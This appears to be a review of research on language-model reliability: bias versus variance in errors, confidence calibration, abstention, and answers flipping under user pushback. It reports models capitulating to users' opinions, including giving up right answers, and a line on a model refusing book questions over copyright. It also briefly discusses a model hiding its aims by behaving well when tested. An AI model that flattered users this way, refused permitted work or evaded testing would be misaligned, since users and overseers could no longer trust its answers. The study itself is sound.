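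For the programming problems, they scored each unit test as passed or failed and used the squared-error formula above. For multiple choice, they mainly used a version based on logarithms. Each run gives a probability distribution f over the options, and f̄ is the geometric mean of these distributions, rescaled to add up to one. The formula becomes

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f),

where y puts all the probability on the right answer and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. D(y ‖ f̄) takes the place of bias², and the average of D(f̄ ‖ f) takes the place of variance. The squared-error version gave similar patterns.

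The clearest finding was that error incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or, on programming problems, took more actions. Because models reason for longer on harder questions, the team also split runs on the same question at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their incoherence was substantially higher.

Developers can also make a model reason for longer by raising its reasoning budget. This improved accuracy and slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The drop in incoherence was much smaller than the increase the team saw when a model happened to reason for longer than usual. The team suggests that a larger budget gives a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes, but could not check this because the companies do not publish how budgets work.

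The effect of model size on incoherence varied with question difficulty. The team grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions.

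Combining answers reduced incoherence. The team collected 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged its stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. Averaging E independent runs should divide the variance by E, and the measured variance fell at that rate while bias did not change. For the variable model above, averaging five runs would cut variance from 0.24 to 0.048 and leave bias² at 0.16, so incoherence would fall from 0.60 to 0.23. Voting can reduce error more than averaging, because it turns a 60% share for the right answer into a definite right answer. Hägele and colleagues note that combining answers is often impractical for an AI that acts in the world, since it can't take back an action and try again.

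### Training a model to imitate an optimiser

To study goal-seeking in a controlled setting, Hägele and colleagues trained small language models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the best value of something. The task was to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function in four dimensions. A hand-written program moved downhill from 20,000 random starting points in steps of equal length, and the models learned to predict its next step as a string of digits. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. In the test, each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 new points, starting each step where the previous one ended.

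Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did. The team concludes that the models learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The models ran at temperature zero, so variance here means scatter between paths from different starting points rather than differences between identical runs.

The team explains this by treating a language model as a dynamical system, meaning something whose state changes over time according to a rule. Each token the model writes changes the text from which it produces the next. Very few dynamical systems move steadily towards a fixed goal, so developers have to train a model to act as an optimiser as well as to have the right goal. Small deviations also accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them. The team offers this explanation as motivation and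 does not test whether it is the actual mechanism.

In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the same argument would rule out almost any useful ability. Very few dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models do, because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that this was his point, since every such property takes work. He added that companies train models to make fewer errors but do little to influence whether the remaining errors are bias or variance. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether bias or variance will shrink faster in a large model.

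RobertM also questions what the small models' bias represents. They missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path, which is different from pursuing the wrong goal. This weakens the experiment's link to the safety question, since the worry there is about a capable AI with the wrong goal.

### Why the ratio can mislead

Error incoherence can rise while a model improves. In the table, the model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly makes a quarter as many errors as the one with a 60% chance and has lower variance, but its incoherence is higher. If a model is right with probability p on every question, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of p, which is the same as the model's accuracy.

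Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a sharper form of this problem in the logarithmic version. When each run returns a single letter, the geometric mean puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is right, bias almost vanishes and the formula counts every error as variance. A model that picks the right option in eight runs out of nine therefore has an incoherence of 1.00, the maximum, while one that picks the same wrong option in eight runs out of nine has 0.125. (Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini for probabilities instead of letters in their main results, so this problem mostly affects the comparisons of model size.)

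Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. But the other four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families, as they did on GPQA. Larger models gave steadier answers even to hard questions, so the rise in error incoherence on those questions is poor evidence that models become more erratic as they get larger.

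RobertM had already complained in February 2026 that the paper emphasised the few results in which incoherence rose with size. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the relationship was clearly positive in two of three settings. One was the optimiser experiment, and the other was a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six other people ranked them by coherence. Only the third setting measured errors by a working language model, and its results were mixed.

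The result for reasoning length holds up better. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning. By the algebra above, that would tend to lower incoherence, but incoherence rose. Comparing runs on the same question also removes most of the concern about difficulty. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. That would be a property of the questions rather than of the models, but users would still see more scattered answers when the reasoning is long.

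### What the result means for AI safety

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will probably be inconsistent, and that researchers should worry relatively more about training a model towards a badly chosen goal. RobertM replies that a powerful AI could have very little error, nearly all of it variance rather than bias, and still pursue harmful goals competently. Sohl-Dickstein thinks high incoherence would be good news even then, because unintended behaviour would differ between copies of the model and over time.

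The experiments can't settle this disagreement. The team had no right answers for the open-ended versions of the safety questions, so it could measure only how much the replies varied. It also believes the training goals were sound for the tasks it chose, and warns that bias could come to dominate where a goal is poorly specified. Sohl-Dickstein says a model secretly pursuing its own aim would count as a case of high bias. But if the model behaved well whenever someone tested it, there would be no errors to classify.

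Some of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which many readers took to mean muddled thinking. Replying in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a member of the research team suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for safety. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised that the accompanying blog post had been rushed, and the team revised it.

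Variance can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) suggests that an AI on a long task may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the error disappears, but reports no results.

### Reasoning and majority votes

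*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a result that at first seems to contradict the Hot Mess study. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, eight times per problem, on five sets of mathematics, science and general questions, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 32B model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 30% to 49%.

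Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers. Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, and their measure of variance includes switches between right and wrong answers. A model could therefore make fewer kinds of mistake when it reasons than when it doesn't, but still switch between right and wrong answers more often when its reasoning is longer.

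Majority voting works less well when a model's wrong answers match. If the right answer is 12 and three of eight runs give it, 12 wins the vote when the other five runs all give different answers, but loses when they all give 14. But reasoning also made Qwen3 right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the runs were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, which roughly cancelled the effect of matching errors. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors of a single run, both for models that reasoned and for models that did not.

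Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that came with signs of confidence, such as high token probabilities. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Voting can also make results worse on hard questions, as with the invented model that fell from 40% to 32%. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Bahuguna in which voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions in GPQA's hardest set for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

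### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Hot Mess measurements on models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from a test by Graham and colleagues. It covers 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 questions that have a single clear reading and are either high-stakes or have an obvious good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. This rules out ambiguous questions and a lack of preference as reasons for varied answers. Each model answered each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another.

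The 16 models rarely contradicted themselves. Each model's 20 answers to a question were all compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. On average, the answers to a question were equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions. For comparison, a version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 and gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was.

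These figures do not show whether the remaining errors of 2026 models are mostly bias or variance, because a model that gave the same bad advice 20 times would count as perfectly coherent. Graham and colleagues also switched reasoning off where they could and set it to low for the other reasoning models, so their test does not cover long reasoning. *Latent Coherence* (2026) does examine reasoning length in seven frontier models, but it tests a different kind of coherence, namely whether a model's probability estimates obey the laws of probability. The two models that did best on that test reasoned the least.

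## Do models know how likely they are to be right?

A model's mistakes do less damage if its stated confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. The employer could then accept the grades given with 95% confidence and check those given with 60%. Most models in published tests state more confidence than their accuracy warrants. The gap varies widely between models and tends to grow as questions get harder.

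Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared 11 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They preregistered the study, which means they committed themselves in advance to a set of analyses and could not pick the most striking ones afterwards. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, an overconfidence of nine points. (Weighted by the number of questions, the study's tables for individual models give about 81% and 72%. The two levels are therefore uncertain, but the gap is again nine points.)

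The gap depends on the mix of questions. The table shows the average of the 11 models on each of the six question sets.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Answer science questions | 96% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Answer questions about a passage | 94% | −12 points |
| BoolQ | Judge trivia statements true or false | 82% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR | Solve logic puzzles | 59% | +25 points |
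| LifeEval | Guess an age at death | 53% | +7 points |
| HaluEval | Rate answers, about half of them false | 52% | +17 points |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. This is the hard-easy effect, which psychologists have long observed in people.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On the logic puzzles, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both stated about 81% confidence, but o3 was right 97% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 42%. (The analysis covers only the 86 of 230 puzzles for which every model gave a usable reply.) o3 was underconfident on five of the six sets, though by only about 0.1 points on LifeEval. On HaluEval, the prompt presented each answer as the model's own, and 52% of the answers were true. o3's average confidence there was 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 96%.

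### Guessing an age at death

The question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the table alone can't show that difficulty causes the overconfidence. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same.

A typical question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model predicts his age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within five years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the minimum age or the margin. The margin can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and a wider one makes the question easier.

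The team then calculates the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age. For a guess of k and a margin of r years, it is

p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r.

Here qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and Sᵢ is the chance that the person in the question survives to age i. Suppose a woman is 97, and the chances of dying at 97, 98 and 99 are 30%, 35% and 40% (invented figures). A guess that she will die at 98, give or take one year, is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.4, or about 73%. A model that stated 60% confidence would be underconfident by 13 points.

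With a margin of one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average stated probability was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

The five models that the team classed as reasoning models were much better at judging how likely they were to be right than the six it classed as chat models, even though the two groups' guesses were about equally good. The reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right and the chat models' had 52.8%, while the best possible guesses would have had 56.8%. But average confidence was 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

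Michael and colleagues also measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, defining difficulty as one minus the best possible chance of being right. A slope of 1 means that a model states the same confidence however hard the question is. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, had an average confidence of 80% and a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053, so its overconfidence barely rose as questions got harder.

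Some models may have memorized the life tables during training. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 to search each model's written reasoning for specific table values, and it found strong evidence of recall in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1% of o3's. Recall can't explain the reasoning models' whole advantage, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed such evidence in only one of 751 answers and still had a slope of 0.18. But several of the chat models were older or smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

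### Why harder questions bring more overconfidence

Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation. If a model has only a rough sense of how likely it is to be right, its confidence will follow its accuracy imperfectly and stay closer to the middle of the range. Its stated confidence will therefore usually be too high when its true chance of being right is very low, and too low when that chance is very high.

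The LifeEval results fit this pattern. From the hardest margin to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. On a straight line through those two results, stated confidence matches the true probability at about 66%, with overconfidence below that point and underconfidence above it. This explanation does not require models to overestimate their own abilities.

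Researchers can also create a hard-easy effect by accident. If they define hard questions as the ones a model got wrong, its accuracy on those questions is zero and any confidence looks excessive. LifeEval avoids this problem because the life tables determine the difficulty before the model answers.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain why the models were overconfident overall, since it would make overconfidence and underconfidence cancel on questions of average difficulty. Michael and colleagues suggest that models also lack relevant knowledge without knowing it, and that training on human preferences may reward a confident tone. Regression to the mean also doesn't explain why a model should have only a rough sense of difficulty when the question states whether the margin is one year or twenty. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence barely changed, which looks more like ignoring difficulty than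 estimating it imprecisely.

### Calibration in newer models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that the questions do not end up in training data. There are 50 questions in each of four categories. Some ask the model to picture a physical scene, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others need precise arithmetic, or ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The "unknowable" questions ask for facts that a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

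Each model answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating the true chance of being right. But a Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a fairer comparison is between each model and an imaginary one with the same accuracy that always states that accuracy as its confidence.

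| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
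| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last five models in the table did worse than the random guesser. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it could have with the same accuracy. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the answers it gave high confidence were often wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the confidence figures were about as useful as one fixed number. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most from varying its confidence.

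Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Its expected calibration error of 0.069 means it understated its accuracy by at most about seven percentage points overall. The stronger models were also underconfident on the unknowable questions, stating about 25% confidence but guessing right more often.

Newer models were not always better calibrated, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. More reasoning improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. At high effort the score was 0.121, but the difference from the standard setting was well within the variation between runs.

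The test counts a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, which adds about 0.19 to the total for that question. This helps a model that would otherwise have been confidently wrong. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, on 18.7% of questions, and most refusals on questions about books were due to copyright concerns rather than doubt.

### An audit with financial documents

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), from the company Toryx, tested six 2026 models on a task closer to office work. Sánchez invented a folder of financial documents and wrote 41 questions that each required linking two to five pieces of information. A model might have to find which version of a fund's rules applied on a certain date, then work out whether those rules allowed a purchase. Each model searched the documents with software tools, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.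 It answered every question six times, three with only the necessary documents in the folder and three with the full folder.

When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the necessary documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. When it was given the full folder, it stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of 123 answers. Its confidence then averaged 98.4%, and it was right 81.4% of the time.

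Claude Fable 5 came closer to calibration. When given only the necessary documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. With the full folder, there were 81 such answers, with an average confidence of 93.5% and an accuracy of 88.9%. But when it stated between 80% and 89% confidence, it was right only about 65% of the time in both conditions.

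Sánchez reports the number of answers, their accuracy and their average confidence in four bands, which is enough to compare all six models across their full range of answers.

| Model | Accuracy, necessary documents | Overconfidence | Accuracy, full folder | Overconfidence | AUROC, full folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 2 points | 81% | 8 points | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89% | 2 points | 81% | 8 points | 0.76 |
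| Qwen3.8-Max | 87% | 5 points | 74% | 11 points | 0.85 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 13 points | 74% | 21 points | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 15 points | 73% | 21 points | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 16 points | 79% | 19 points | 0.57 |

(The table leaves out a few answers that came without a number. The AUROC figures treat all answers in one band as ties.)

All six models were overconfident in both conditions, and more so when they had to search the full folder. The hard-easy effect would predict this, although the change for any one model is small relative to the uncertainty of a 41-question test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on ffrench-Constant and colleagues' questions and badly here, so a calibration score from one task may not carry over to another.

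GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence also seemed to change little when it ran out of search budget. This happened in 25 runs with the full folder, and the model had to answer with what it had found. Only 44% of those answers were right, but at most five had a confidence below 90%.

Some of the apparent errors came from the grading program, which could reject a right answer because of its format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A more tolerant program changed 46 answers from wrong to right, about 3% of the total. Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions were defective. When the six models had the full folder, they stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers, but this fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. The gaps in the table are therefore probably somewhat too large, but confident errors remained common under every grading method Sánchez tried.

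### Predicting success in advance

A model can also estimate its chance of solving a problem before it starts work. Such forecasts would help a mathematician decide which problems to give it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested this on unsolved problems in geometric analysis in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks.

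After an audit, 87 clear and open problems remained. The model's average forecast of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% on every problem. The team checked the solutions with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, although some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet cover.

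The forecasts still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. This ranking ability is uncertain because the model solved only nine problems, and several of those were linked and shared a proof.

The way the model chose its problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success on each of many conjectures, and its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Only conjectures with estimates of at least 50% make the list, so the list contains only overestimates. A list chosen by someone else would have tested the model's forecasts in general more fairly, but the practical lesson still holds for a mathematician who asks a model to suggest promising problems.

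Researchers can detect overconfidence in a debate without knowing who deserved to win, because the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates between ten models from 2024 and early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case, the models put their chances of winning at 72.9% on average. By the end, both sides put their chances at 75% or higher in 61.7% of the debates. When models debated a copy of themselves, their average starting figure was 64.1%, but it was 50.0% when the prompt added that their chance was exactly 50%.

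### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A badly calibrated model can still be good at discrimination, which means stating higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In Sánchez's test with the full folder, Qwen3.8-Max was more overconfident than Claude Fable 5, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. All ten of Qwen's answers with a stated confidence below 60% were wrong, and 93% of those at 90% or above were right, so a user could learn to distrust its lower figures. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer the same high confidence, so its figures offered little help in choosing which answers to check. Each model gave only 23 to 32 wrong answers, so smaller differences in the AUROC column may be due to chance.

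AUROC also tends to rise with a model's ability at the task, which is why Servajean and Servajean use the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. The first quantity they need, d′, measures how well a model performs the task itself. Suppose a model must say whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. It reports a deletion in 84% of the sentences that have one (the hit rate) and in 16% of those that don't (the false-alarm rate). Then

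d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1 − (−1) = 2,

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.75, which means the ratings reflect only part of the information behind the answers.

The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, so all three models' confidence helped distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The ratio also varied between tasks for the same model. On the deleted "the" task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, which would tend to raise its AUROC however well it assessed its own answers. The ratios on that task differed too little to show that GPT-5 was better at assessing its answers. Each test used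 at least 10,000 sentences, so sampling error is small, but the tasks were much simpler than most of what people ask models to do.

Calculating d′ requires a task with two possible answers. For open questions, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) proposes a measure from information theory, which divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. The result is 0 if confidence reveals nothing about which answers are right and 1 if it reveals exactly which ones are. If a model states 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 54 right, then states 40% confidence on another 40 and gets 16 right, its confidence removes about 24% of the uncertainty about which answers are right.

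### Saying "I don't know"

A model that can judge how likely it is to be right can decline to answer when its chances are poor. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 90%.

Sánchez's results with the necessary documents show how much confidence figures could matter under this rule. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence every time, so it would answer all 123 times, get 102 right and 21 wrong, and score −87. Claude Fable 5 would answer only the 97 times it stated at least 90%, get 92 right and five wrong, and score +47. If it answered every time regardless of its confidence, it would score −7.

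Models can adjust to such stakes when a prompt describes them. In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean warned the three models that one of the two possible answers would have very serious consequences if wrong. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other two models did so in most cases. For the invented model with a d′ of 2, a shift as large as GPT-5's would cut false reports of a deletion from 16% to about 5%, but also cut correct reports from 84% to about 66%.

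Abstention tests check whether a model will decline to answer without such a warning. Kirichenko and colleagues built the best-known one, AbstentionBench, in 2025. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes it as drawing on 20 collections of questions and covering six reasons why a question may have no answer, such as a missing fact on which it depends. For example, "How many apples does Sam have left after giving away three?" can't be answered if nobody has said how many he started with. The test also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always declining.

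AbstentionBench showed that training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer, according to *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.4, which declined less often the more it reasoned. The study showed six vision-language models, which process images as well as text, 6,069 pictures with instructions for a robot. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that was missing from the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when it could refer to more than one object, as in "pick up the cup" with three cups on the table.

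These results seem to conflict with LifeEval, where reasoning models were better calibrated. But a model only has to give a probability in a calibration test, while in an abstention test it has to object to the question without being prompted. During a long chain of reasoning, a model may fill in a missing fact with a plausible assumption and then answer as if the question had supplied it. The abstention tests do not establish that this caused the results.

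A model may also recognise that it is guessing and answer anyway. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' study, the prompt defined 25% confidence as a random guess, and the models mostly gave that figure on questions with unknowable answers. In Sánchez's full-folder test, Qwen3.8-Max submitted all ten of its least confident answers, even though its average confidence in them was 40%. The instructions asked for an answer and gave no credit for declining. Many tests that developers use to compare models do the same.

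## How easily does a user change a model's answer?

The employer changed the model's grade from 5 to 8 with one sentence. Researchers study such changes with a short scripted conversation. They ask the model a question, push back on its answer with a line such as "Are you sure?", and ask for the answer again. They say the model has flipped if its second answer differs from its first.

### Why one flip rate misleads

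Studies often report a flip rate, the share of questions on which the model changes its answer. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 two-option questions and get 80 right. After pushback, A changes ten right answers and ten wrong ones, so it still has 80 right. B changes two right answers and 18 wrong ones, so it now has 96 right. Both have a flip rate of 20%, but only B became more accurate.

| Invented model | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Flip rate | Right after pushback |
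|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 20% | 80 |
| B | 2 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 20% | 96 |
| Never changes an answer | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 80 |
| Changes every answer | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 20 |

The final score isn't enough either, because A ends with the same score as a model that ignores the user. A tester has to count capitulations and corrections separately. The number of right and wrong answers the model started with also matters. A model that is usually right has few mistakes to correct, so even random changes lower its score. If a model with 80 right answers out of 100 changed a fifth of its answers regardless of whether they were right, it would lose 16 right answers, gain four and end with 68.

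Some answers would also have changed without any pushback, as Hu and Qu found when they only asked small models from 2024 to double-check. Measuring how often pushback changes answers therefore requires a control condition without pushback.

### Stating an opinion and questioning an answer

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, October 2026) tests how pushback changes the answers of 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in about 760,000 replays. Each replay sends the model a recorded conversation with the question, an earlier answer (usually the model's own), one line of pushback and a request for a final answer. The control removes only the pushback. The effect of a line is the flip rate (the share of questions on which the model changes its answer) with the line minus the flip rate without it. For example, a model that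 flips on 30% of questions after the pushback and 8% in the control has an effect of 22 percentage points.

In most of the replays, the model read one of 240 short first-person accounts and judged whether the narrator's action was morally wrong or acceptable. In one account, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 of its first answers and again in the control. After the line "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong", it changed its verdict to "wrong". Huang and Zhang do not treat either verdict as correct, so the results measure how far a model moves but not whether the change was justified.

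Some of the lines stated the opposite verdict, with varying confidence. Others only challenged the answer, as in "I don't think your answer is right". A model that shifted its answer a lot after one kind of line often shifted it little after the other.

| Model | Effect of a fairly confident opposite opinion | Effect of "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
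| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Sonnet 4.6 appears much firmer than Sonnet 5 when tested with opinions, but less firm when tested with challenges. Huang and Zhang compared the rankings of ten models under different lines using rank correlations, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under two lines and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.82 between opinions of different strength and 0.88 between polite challenges of different strength, but −0.01 between an opinion and a challenge. The same pattern appeared, somewhat more weakly, with 80 new accounts and reworded lines.

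A more confident user did not always move the model further. Haiku 4.5 moved by 35.6 points when the user leaned towards the opposite verdict but by only 10.8 when the user was certain of it, while Sonnet 5 moved further as the user's confidence rose. Exact wording also mattered, especially for challenges. The effect on Sonnet 5 differed by about 20 points between an earlier version of the mild challenge and the final one.

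Pushback also made models more likely to answer "no" to yes/no questions, which can distort a flip rate. Suppose a model has called an action acceptable and the user says it was wrong. A lean towards "no" then looks like a flip if the tester asks "Was the action acceptable?", but like firmness if the tester asks "Was the action wrong?". When Huang and Zhang averaged over both phrasings, the models' rankings under opinions and under challenges were more alike, with a correlation of 0.65, but the correlation was 0.34 when they counted only the phrasing in which a flip requires a "yes". They therefore rely mainly on free replies that end with a verdict.

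The user had little or no effect on two models' answers. Neither the fairly confident opinion nor the mild challenge had a measurable effect on Opus 5, even on questions where its first answers had varied. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in two of 24,000 replays of its first answers. However, Astra's replays included a record of its earlier reasoning, while nine of the other models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum. The results for those nine may not hold when they reason at length.

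### Borderline questions

Huang and Zhang also used the 21 first answers to identify each model's borderline questions, those where at least four answers went against the majority. On average, the fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on these questions than on those where all 21 answers agreed. For the mild challenge, the difference was about 37 points. These differences exclude flips that borderline questions produce without pushback, which the control had already removed.

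Sonnet 5 had only ten borderline questions. The user's opinion shifted its answers by 91.7 points on those and by 17.5 points on the questions where its first answers were unanimous. Its overall figure of 25.5 points therefore depends heavily on how many borderline questions the test happened to contain. With equal numbers of borderline and unanimous questions, the overall figure would have been about 55 points.

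A large effect on a borderline question may be reasonable. A model that is almost evenly divided needs only weak evidence to tip it, and a thoughtful user's opinion might supply that. Flips on unanimous questions are harder to defend, and they were common enough to matter. Each model answered 175 to 223 of the 240 questions unanimously, and these questions produced about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. (Unanimity in 21 answers does not prove that a model was certain, since it is compatible with a chance of up to 13% of giving the other answer.)

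### Corrections and capitulations in arithmetic

Huang and Zhang gave six of the models a set of arithmetic problems on which they could tell corrections from capitulations. Each problem describes a small program with two counters, the first starting at 60 and the second at 10. In each round, the program adds the second counter to the first if the first is even, subtracts it if the first is odd, and then raises the second by one. Other rules keep both numbers small. The model has to say whether the first counter ends above or below a certain value.

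Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers on these problems. Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after the fairly confident opinion and by 65 after the mild challenge. After the fairly confident opinion, Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points. As with models A and B, a single flip rate would not show this difference.

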